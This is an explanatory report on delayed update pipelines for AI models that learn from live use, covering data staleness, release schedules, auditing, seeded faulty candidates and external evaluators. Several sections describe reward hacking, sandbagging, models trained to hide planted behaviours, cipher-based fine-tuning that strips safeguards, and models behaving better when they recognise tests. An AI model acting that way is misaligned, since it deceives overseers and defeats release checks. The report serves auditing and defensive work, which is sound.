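Cursor's argument for speed depends on the need for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model being trained. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. Jain explains that this method averages over actions sampled from the current model. Once the weights change, the old samples come from a different model, so the average is no longer quite right.

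Suppose that in some situation the old model suggested edit A 90% of the time and edit B 10% of the time, while the new one suggests each half the time. In 1,000 records from the old model, B appears about 100 times, though the new model would have suggested it about 500 times. The developer can correct for this with importance weighting, which gives each record of B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each record of A a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The average then comes out right, but B's part of it is based on about 100 records instead of 500, so chance affects the result more.

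An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences compound in long answers. If the new model were 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the whole answer would get a weight of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Training methods usually cap such weights, which makes learning steadier but brings back some of the error the weights were meant to correct.

Jackson and colleagues add that live rewards are already noisy and need large batches. Older data would make learning harder still and increase the risk of training a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cassano said in the podcast that Cursor was shortening the cycle for a similar reason, to keep training stable while it looked for good settings, and that it expected to lengthen the cycle again as the model took on longer tasks.

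Cursor's live loop keeps data fresh by training fully on-policy, but this leaves GPUs unused for long periods while Cursor waits for users. The model also gets only one attempt at each live request. In simulation, it can try the same task 16 or 128 times, which makes it much easier to see which choices helped.

### How much stale data a model can tolerate

Developers accept slightly outdated data in simulated training because waiting for fresh data leaves chips idle. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one group of machines generates attempts at tasks while another keeps updating the weights, so an attempt may come from a version of the model that is several steps old. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran this part of Composer 2's training, informally estimated in the same podcast that the method might lose "a few percent" but more than made up for it by using capacity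 that would otherwise sit idle.

Even so, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes considerable effort to limit staleness. Cursor sends new weights after every training step to the generating machines, which can switch to them partway through an attempt, so that later tokens come from a newer model. Cursor also records which parts of the network handled each token, because small rounding differences can otherwise send the same token through different parts during training, making even data from the right version look slightly off-policy.

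Other groups have tested staleness more directly. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster by overlapping generation and training, with no loss in final quality. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary training objective lost accuracy on maths problems when the data were several versions old. An objective that allowed for the data's age performed about as well as training on fresh data, up to roughly eight versions. The method in *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) matched on-policy training using data at least 256 updates old, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

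256 updates would take 21 to 64 hours at the pace of Composer 2's simulated training, where each step took 5 to 15 minutes. But the age of the data matters less than how much the model has changed since. A weekly release may contain many training steps, and Cassano says the steps in Cursor's live loop are very large, so being 256 small updates behind isn't equivalent to being 256 releases behind. The experiments mostly used problems whose answers a program can check, so they don't show how well a model learns from users' reactions to an old version.

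A delayed pipeline can avoid much of the problem. The programmer's correction about the removed function is a supervised example, and the right answer is the same whichever version of the model made the mistake. For tasks with a checkable outcome, the developer can have the current model attempt the held request many times in a closed environment and grade the new attempts. For votes and other reactions that can't be recreated, the developer should store the probability of each token when the model writes it, so that it can apply importance weighting later.

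A chatbot still loses something by training on older conversations. The closest published measurement of this loss is probably Meta's comparison of newer and older prompts for its AI characters, described earlier, which found a 10.6% relative difference in its engagement measure.

### Releasing often despite a long delay

Releases can be frequent even when each update takes a long time, because work on successive candidates can overlap. The developer can collect next week's data while testing this week's candidate, and so release every week even though each update takes 8.75 days.

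Each candidate then learns from older models' data. On this schedule, training for a candidate starts 1.5 days after the previous candidate has reached all users and become the incumbent. But about three-quarters of the new candidate's data come from the model one release older than the incumbent, and most of the rest come from the model two releases older.

More frequent releases create a harder problem because candidates overlap. A candidate takes 132 hours, or 5.5 days, to go from the start of training to full release. If the developer started one every day, five earlier candidates would still be awaiting a decision when each new one began. The developer could train the new candidate from the incumbent, without what those five had learned, or from the latest unapproved candidate. If it chose the unapproved candidate, one rejection would rule out every later candidate built on the rejected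 one.

Staged release also limits how often the developer can release updates. If the developer avoids overlapping canaries, as Google advises, the 96 hours of canary and wider release allow at most about 91 releases a year, compared with about 1,750 for a five-hour loop.

### What theory predicts

Researchers have studied delay in a simplified setting called a bandit problem. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is the reward it lost by not choosing the best option every time.

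*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay depends on whether each option's average reward stays fixed. If it does, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, and the worse one draws one more complaint per 100 conversations. With 1 million conversations a day and 8.75 days of delay, the delay adds at most about 87,500 complaints, whether the system runs for one year or ten.

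In an adversarial setting, rewards may change in any way, including in response to what the learner does. The extra loss then keeps growing. One way to handle a delay of d rounds is to run d + 1 separate learners that take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Over T rounds, each learner has T/(d + 1) turns and, ignoring constants, a regret of about √(T/(d + 1)). Their total regret is

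(d + 1) · √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1) · T)

With weekly rounds and a two-week delay, this is √3, or about 1.7, times the regret without delay. The extra regret is about 5.3 units after one year and 10.6 after four. An assistant's situation is probably somewhere in between, since most facts about software change slowly but attackers adapt. The delay slows the attackers too, though.

A related result concerns the number of updates. In *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied a learner that chooses between two options and may change its policy only a few times. With M batches of trials, the regret grows roughly as

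T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M)))

compared with √T for constant updating. For 1 million trials, constant updating gives a regret of about 1,000, while three batches give about 2,700 and five give about 1,250. The batches have to be unequal. With three, the learner updates after about 2,700 trials and again after about 139,000. A few well-timed updates can therefore achieve nearly as much as constant ones, provided that the best option doesn't change. This may hold for a question such as how long users like answers to be, but two updates clearly can't cover a year of changes to software libraries.

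### Evidence from recommender systems

Companies that recommend videos and advertisements have measured the value of updating models frequently for longer than chatbot developers have. In 2014, He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* that training daily instead of weekly reduced their measure of prediction error by about 1%.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, later shortened the interval to minutes. In *Monolith* (2022), Liu, Zou and colleagues tested how well a model ranked clicked advertisements above unclicked ones on a public dataset. The model scored about 79.4% without online updates, 79.7% with updates every five hours and 79.8% with updates every 30 minutes. Updating every five hours therefore gave most of the gain. The difference between online and batch training was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's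 own advertising models.

ByteDance refreshed the numbers that represent individual users and items every minute or so, but it updated the shared network that combines them only about once a day, because the network changed slowly. An assistant could similarly keep new facts in a searchable store and general skills in weights that pass through the full gate.

Tencent's recommender system Ekko, which Sima, Fu and colleagues described in 2022, cut the time for an update to reach its servers from dozens of minutes to 2.4 seconds, partly by skipping the usual validation before release. Ekko monitors the quality of the service and rolls the model back when an update does harm. Releasing updates before checking them suits a system in which a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds of someone's time.

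Later systems have not always used shorter retraining intervals. In 2023, Pinterest's engineers reported that a ranking model that takes users' latest actions as input needed more frequent retraining than its predecessor, and they settled on twice a week. This input let the model respond to what a user had just done without an update to its weights, which removed some of the need for retraining.

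These results probably overstate the value of speed for an assistant, because a recommender has to learn about a new video from people's reactions, while an assistant can read a new document immediately.

### A fixed lag or slower growth

Delay can hold back a model's progress in two ways. If improvements come mainly from outside the loop, such as from new research or larger training runs, the pipeline reaches each level of quality 8.75 days later than it otherwise would, and this lag does not grow.

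If better models produce better training data, the delay also slows growth. A toy model shows by how much. Suppose that quality would grow at a continuous rate r without delay, and that its growth at any moment depends on the model that was in service τ weeks earlier. The actual growth rate, λ, then satisfies

λ = r · e^(−λτ)

If r is 10% a week and τ is 1.25 weeks, λ is about 8.9%, and quality after a year would be 42% lower than without the delay. Adding the average wait for a weekly training run raises τ to 1.75 weeks and lowers λ to 8.6%. If r were only 1% a week, λ would be 0.99% with a delay of 1.25 weeks, and quality after a year would be less than 1% lower.

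The loss therefore depends on how fast the loop improves itself, and no published measurement suggests a rate near 10% a week. At that rate, quality would multiply by 181 in a year, which is hard to interpret for most measures of an assistant. Real systems also have diminishing returns, and much of their progress comes from outside the loop.

In the same toy model, a gate that rejected half of the real improvement would do more damage than the delay, because it would halve r to 5%. The loss may be smaller in practice, since TRUST, the strict gate described earlier, rejected most real improvements but still finished slightly ahead of the greedy gate on average.

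### Labels, compute and staff

The pipeline also costs money, and most of that cost recurs with each release. At a minute per label, the 2,900 fresh labels in the earlier example take about 48 hours a week. Reviewing 1,000 flagged items takes another 17 hours, and a release panel might take 12. The total is 77 hours a week, about two full-time jobs, not counting the engineers who run the system. Keeping a complete copy of the old model ready for the first two days of every week adds about 29% to average serving capacity.

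More frequent releases multiply the work of human testing. A five-hour loop produces almost 34 releases a week, and testing each with 2,900 human labels would take about 1,600 hours a week, the work of 40 full-time people. A loop that fast has to rely mainly on automatic tests and user behaviour. A slower schedule allows time for human review and makes it affordable.

### Security fixes and competitors

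Delay is most worrying when the incumbent has a security fault. Suppose attackers find a phrase that makes the assistant reveal private data. They can use it thousands of times within hours, so a fix that arrives after 8.75 days is nearly useless as a first response. The developer can instead block the phrase with a monitoring classifier, remove the tool that accesses the data, or restore an earlier version through the emergency route.

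The permanent fix may still require new weights. If staff write the training examples themselves, they don't need to hold them for 72 hours to see how users react, which shortens the schedule to 138 hours. Skipping the tests as well would be a mistake, because an untested refusal could block legitimate requests. The temporary measure must therefore work for almost six days while attackers try to reword the phrase.

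Competition puts steadier pressure on the schedule. Grok Build lets programmers choose models from Anthropic and Google as well as SpaceX's own, according to Engadget, so a user who finds one model slow to improve can easily switch. A developer losing customers may be tempted to shorten the hold or drop a test, particularly because people see the benefit of a faster release at once but often don't see the faults that a test prevents.

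Cursor's history suggests that the advantage of a fast loop may be modest. On CursorBench, Cursor scored Composer 1 at 38.0, Composer 1.5 at 44.2 and Composer 2 at 61.3. It credits the last improvement to more pretraining on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The benchmark is the company's own, and these scores can't be compared directly with the gains of 2% to 3% from live learning. But Composer 1 and Composer 2 were about five months apart, and another nine days would have lengthened that gap by only about 6%. In the podcast, Dzhulgakov called live learning "the cherry on top", though Cassano hoped that its contribution would one day be large.

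If live learning became the main source of improvement, a developer with a nine-day delay would fall further behind a faster competitor each month, as in the toy model. Voluntary waiting would then be hard to sustain.

### When memory or a longer context is enough

That depends partly on how much an assistant can learn without changing its weights. Patel sets out the case that it can learn nearly everything this way. Models are getting better at using what they read within a session, and they can read more and more of it. An employee may need six months to become useful, but if a model could read six months of work at once, it might not need training on the job. Models learn very inefficiently during training, but developers pay for that training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

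If a job produces 10,000 tokens of relevant material an hour, six months of work, or 130 eight-hour days, produces 10.4 million tokens. According to Cursor, Grok 4.7 accepts up to 500,000 tokens in its long-context setting, about a twentieth of that total. Summaries can close some of the gap. Composer's window holds 200,000 tokens, but Cassano says it can work through millions because it learned to summarise its progress and start again from the summary. Composer learned this through training, so its weights had to be updated before context could substitute for further updates.

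Patel favors updating weights. He argues that simulated training works best for tasks a model can repeat thousands of times, such as fixing a program. Nobody can rerun a court case, an election or the founding of a company that way, so a model would have to learn from a few real attempts. He also doubts that a model can keep storing everything it encounters as text, because people compress what they learn, which seems to help them apply it elsewhere. He considers it wasteful that a lab uses 30% to 50% of its compute to serve users without learning from the results.

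*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared weight updates with several substitutes, testing eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, changed only text. GEPA rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook. Four methods retrained all the weights, and the other two compressed information into small add-ons or temporary weight changes.

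The model first learned three unrelated tasks in order: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the model on new examples while pulling it towards its previous answers, was the only method to finish at or above the original score on all three tasks.

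This problem is less serious for prompts than it looks. The experiment carried a single prompt through all three stages, but a developer could save the financial prompt and use it only for financial questions, since the weights haven't changed. That is harder when one request mixes several tasks or when nobody can tell in advance which prompt a request needs.

The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to learn the new facts without disturbing its knowledge of those that had stayed the same. The methods that had best preserved old skills struggled because they also preserved outdated facts. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, adapted best but was sensitive to noisy rewards. None of the eight methods simply searched current documents, the obvious way to handle a changed fact, so the experiment doesn't show that handling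 changed facts requires updating the model's weights.

In a third test, the model worked in an environment that its own earlier actions had changed. Both the ACE playbook and ordinary fine-tuning beat the original model at every task-sequence length, although success still fell as sequences grew longer. Text was therefore enough for at least a small model to learn something useful from experience.

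For the programmer's correction, searching the library's current documentation should work within minutes, without new weights. Retraining makes more sense for a habit that is hard to put into words. Cassano gives the example of tools whose exact behaviour is hard to describe briefly in a prompt, but which a model can learn to use well through practice.

The cases Patel finds most convincing also tend to have slow feedback. If a court takes a year to rule, a pipeline that adds nine days lengthens the wait for that lesson by about 2%. Speed matters far more for an accepted line of code, where feedback arrives within seconds or an hour. But in that setting, a developer can often get practice data from a simulator instead.

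## Checking whether the pipeline catches bad updates

The delay slows a developer down every week, whether or not the gates stop anything. An evaluator can audit past releases to find out whether staff follow the procedure. Staff may follow it perfectly and still approve bad updates, so the evaluator also has to submit updates known to be bad and count how many are approved.

### Auditing a sample of releases

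With weekly releases, an auditor has 52 releases to choose from each year. The auditor should draw the sample at random after the ledger's witnesses have signed the entries, so that staff can't tidy the chosen records first. Sampling is better at finding repeated violations than isolated ones. Suppose three of the 52 releases broke the rules. Checking 12 gives a 55% chance of including at least one of the three, and checking 20 gives 78%. If only one release broke the rules, checking 12 will miss it 77% of the time.

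The auditor first checks that each ledger entry for the release has a valid inclusion proof. The auditor then checks the witnesses' timestamps to confirm that the pass rule was recorded before the scores, and the decision before the first user had access. Finally, the auditor applies the recorded rule to the recorded scores. This last step takes minutes and would catch a candidate that staff approved despite a failing score.

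Users get whatever the servers have loaded, which may not be the approved checkpoint. An auditor on site can pick servers at random and hash the weights, adapter and prompt in use. If 1% of the servers were running something else, checking 300 would give the auditor about a 95% chance of finding one. For an older release, the auditor has to rely on the servers' logs. An auditor without access to the servers can send the same requests to the public service and to a copy of the approved checkpoint, then compare the replies statistically. The requests to the public service should come from ordinary customer accounts, because a developer could serve a known auditor a different model.

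Next, the auditor reruns one of the gate's tests on the stored checkpoint. The new score won't exactly match the original. Kübler and colleagues measured a 1.3% flip rate between repeat runs, which would change about 38 cases in a test of 2,900. Flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out, so the totals should typically differ by about six cases, or 0.2 percentage points. A gap of a full point would need an explanation. The auditor should also ask the checkpoint a few hundred new questions, because the developer's test will miss the same problems every time.

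An auditor who samples entries from the ledger can't find a change that was never entered. To find one, the auditor has to take what the servers were running at some moment and look for the approval. Checking random moments would usually miss a short-lived change. The faulty instructions in xAI's July 2025 incident were live for 16 hours, and 20 random moments in a year would have less than a 4% chance of hitting them. It is better to have a program compare the live configuration with the ledger every few minutes and send a hash of each result to the witnesses. The auditor can then read the list of mismatches. To test the program, the auditor can have someone make a harmless unapproved change and see whether it appears on the list.

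### Signs of decay

A pipeline can pass all these checks even after its gates have become a formality. Most of the evidence of this is in the ledger, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never rejects anything | Rejections in a year | Staff drop weak candidates before submitting them |
| Emergency approvals are rising | Their share of all changes, by quarter | A period of heavy attacks |
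| Pass rules change after results | Edits within two weeks of a failure, and whether they loosen the rule | The failure exposed a mistake in the rule |
| Test sets are old | Uses since the last refresh, and the share of cases that every recent candidate gets right | The set is meant to be permanent, to check old abilities |
| Decisions are getting faster | Time between results and approval | The reports have become clearer |

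If a gate normally rejects one candidate in ten, it has only a 0.4% chance of approving 52 in a row. The auditor can check whether staff are dropping weak candidates before they reach the gate by comparing the ledger with the training computers' records. If those records show 400 fine-tuning runs and the ledger lists 52 candidates, the auditor should ask how staff chose the 52 and whether they used the holdout set to do it.

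Edits to a pass rule are easier to judge, because honest corrections should sometimes tighten it. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, the chance of six edits in a row all loosening the rule would be 1 in 64.

### Seeding known-bad candidates

Records can't show how many bad updates a gate has let through, because nobody recognised those updates as bad. A seeded-fault test avoids this problem because the faults are known in advance. A small team outside the release process makes faulty candidates, submits them among the real ones, and counts how many the pipeline stops and at which stage. There seems to be no published test of this kind on a complete update pipeline.

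The team creates each type of faulty candidate differently. For a poisoned candidate, it adds a few hundred items containing a trigger phrase to the buffer instead of submitting a finished model, which would skip the data screens. For a forgetful candidate, it fine-tunes without replay, which caused forgetting in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. For a reward-hacking candidate, it trains on a reward with a known loophole, such as the discarded tool calls that Composer learned to exploit. For a mislabelled candidate, it swaps some of the accepted and rejected answers in the training data.

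The staff who run the gates shouldn't know which candidates have planted faults, or they may look harder at those. The release system needs the list so that it can keep these candidates away from users, even in a canary. Before the test, the team can record a salted commitment to the list in the ledger, and reveal the list afterwards. Without this record, someone who submitted a malicious candidate could later claim that it was an exercise. The team must also remove its test data from the buffer and make sure that no later candidate starts from the faulty weights.

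If the pipeline stops all 60 seeded candidates, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound applies only to faults like those seeded, and only to the mixture as a whole. If there were 15 candidates of each kind, stopping all 15 poisoned ones would show only that the miss rate for poisoning is below about 18%. Sixty rewordings of one poisoned batch would be even weaker evidence, because the pipeline would probably stop all of them or none.

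An imperfect result is more informative. The figures here are invented.

| Fault | Stopped by screening | Stopped by the gate | Stopped in the shadow run | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Forgetful | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-hacking | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Mislabelled | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

This pipeline stopped 51 of 60 candidates (85%) but missed six of the 15 poisoned ones. With only 15 cases, the true miss rate for poisoning could be anywhere from 16% to 68%. The shadow run stopped four reward-hacking candidates that had passed the gate, so the gate probably needs a new test for reward hacking.

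The team should also include some harmless candidates, such as the incumbent retrained on the same data in a different order. Otherwise a gate that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Human labeling is the main expense. If each seeded candidate needs 2,900 human labels at a minute each, 60 candidates take 2,900 hours. The developer can reduce this by running the automatic tests first and requesting human labels only for candidates that pass.

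### Searching for hidden behaviour

Faults are hardest to find when the model conceals them. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it without being told what it is. In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, and the trainers had taught the model not to reveal it. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game that year, auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so these results rest on very few attempts.

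Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search many times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combined each with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

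The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write the openings of many varied texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped less. Success also depended heavily on the training method. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

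The agent also used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. In other cases, it had relevant evidence but didn't guess what the evidence meant.

These rates are probably too optimistic for a release gate. The agent was allowed ten guesses, which is generous, and it knew that every model had a planted behaviour. The study therefore didn't measure false alarms, which matter for a release gate because there will be nothing to find in most weekly candidates.

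Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did measure false alarms. They studied the case where customers fine-tune a company's model through its public service and may be trying to remove the model's safeguards. Their AI auditor could examine the training data and question the model as it was before and after training. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited each of eight malicious models and five harmless ones 20 times. Every training example in the malicious sets looked harmless by itself, so ordinary content filters missed them.

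| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

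Access to the training data helped the auditor far more than questioning the models did, mainly because the data showed what to ask. In one attack, the harmful training examples were in a cipher that an auditor would have had little reason to try without seeing the data. The auditor worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask both models a dangerous question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer.

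The figures in the column for 1% false alarms are uncertain because each row uses only 100 audits of harmless models, so a single mistake is 1%. One combination of tools detected 4.2% of attacks at that level and 59.5% at the 5% level. Even if the best figure in the 1% column, 56.2%, is right, nearly half of the alarms in a weekly pipeline could be false. If one of 52 candidates a year is malicious, an auditor with that detection rate would raise on average 0.56 correct alarms and 0.51 false ones a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a longer investigation before anyone rejects the candidate.

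### When a model recognises the test

All behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in tests as it does with users. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but in only 1% of cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the gate will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%. If an update raises recognition to 95%, the measured rate will fall to about 1.5%, and the updated model will appear to have improved even though it treats users exactly as before.

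In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest in that family. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 across three models, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

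These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't measure whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts differently when it does, and a model could also answer dishonestly. There is some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. In that work, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour, and introducing reasoning about being in a test reduced it.

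A developer can look for comments about tests in the model's written reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model makes such comments in safety tests and on real users' prompts. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, where Beam mentioned testing more often. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The rate of such comments can also rise during training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite.

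More realistic tests help only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, even in a realistic setting.

A weekly pipeline should measure every candidate's recognition alongside its safety scores. A developer has an advantage over outside researchers because it can use real conversations with its own models. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed, which can distort comparisons that mix conversations from different companies. They also found that the best questions for detecting recognition vary between models, so a fixed set may underestimate recognition. If recognition rises while misbehaviour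 falls, the developer shouldn't count the fall as an improvement without other evidence.

Some of that evidence can come from inside the model. Researchers have changed models' safety-related behaviour by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests, so a developer could run the gate with and without those signals. Hashes and training data are also useful because a model can't change them by behaving well. Seeded faults will reveal this problem only if the team trains some candidates to behave better during tests.

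### Who does the auditing

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, a one-page voluntary commitment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

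On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture has a conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

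OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

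The assessors' access is narrower than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages or have substantive conversations with unapproved employees without OpenAI's involvement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Under Apollo's publishing conditions, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally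 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

None of these arrangements appears to require a check of each update. METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers over four weeks, in which time a weekly pipeline would make about four releases. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, but an annual audit of a weekly pipeline would cover 52 releases and would check individual ones only if the auditor sampled them. California's registry lists auditors but doesn't by itself require them to check any update.

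Embedded evaluators could still examine individual updates if their terms of access allowed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses harm during internal use and weaknesses in a company's procedures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to publicly confirm or disprove. A developer with a delayed pipeline could claim that every checkpoint served since the last audit had first passed its gate. To test this claim, an evaluator would need the ledger, the stored checkpoints and permission to inspect the servers without warning.
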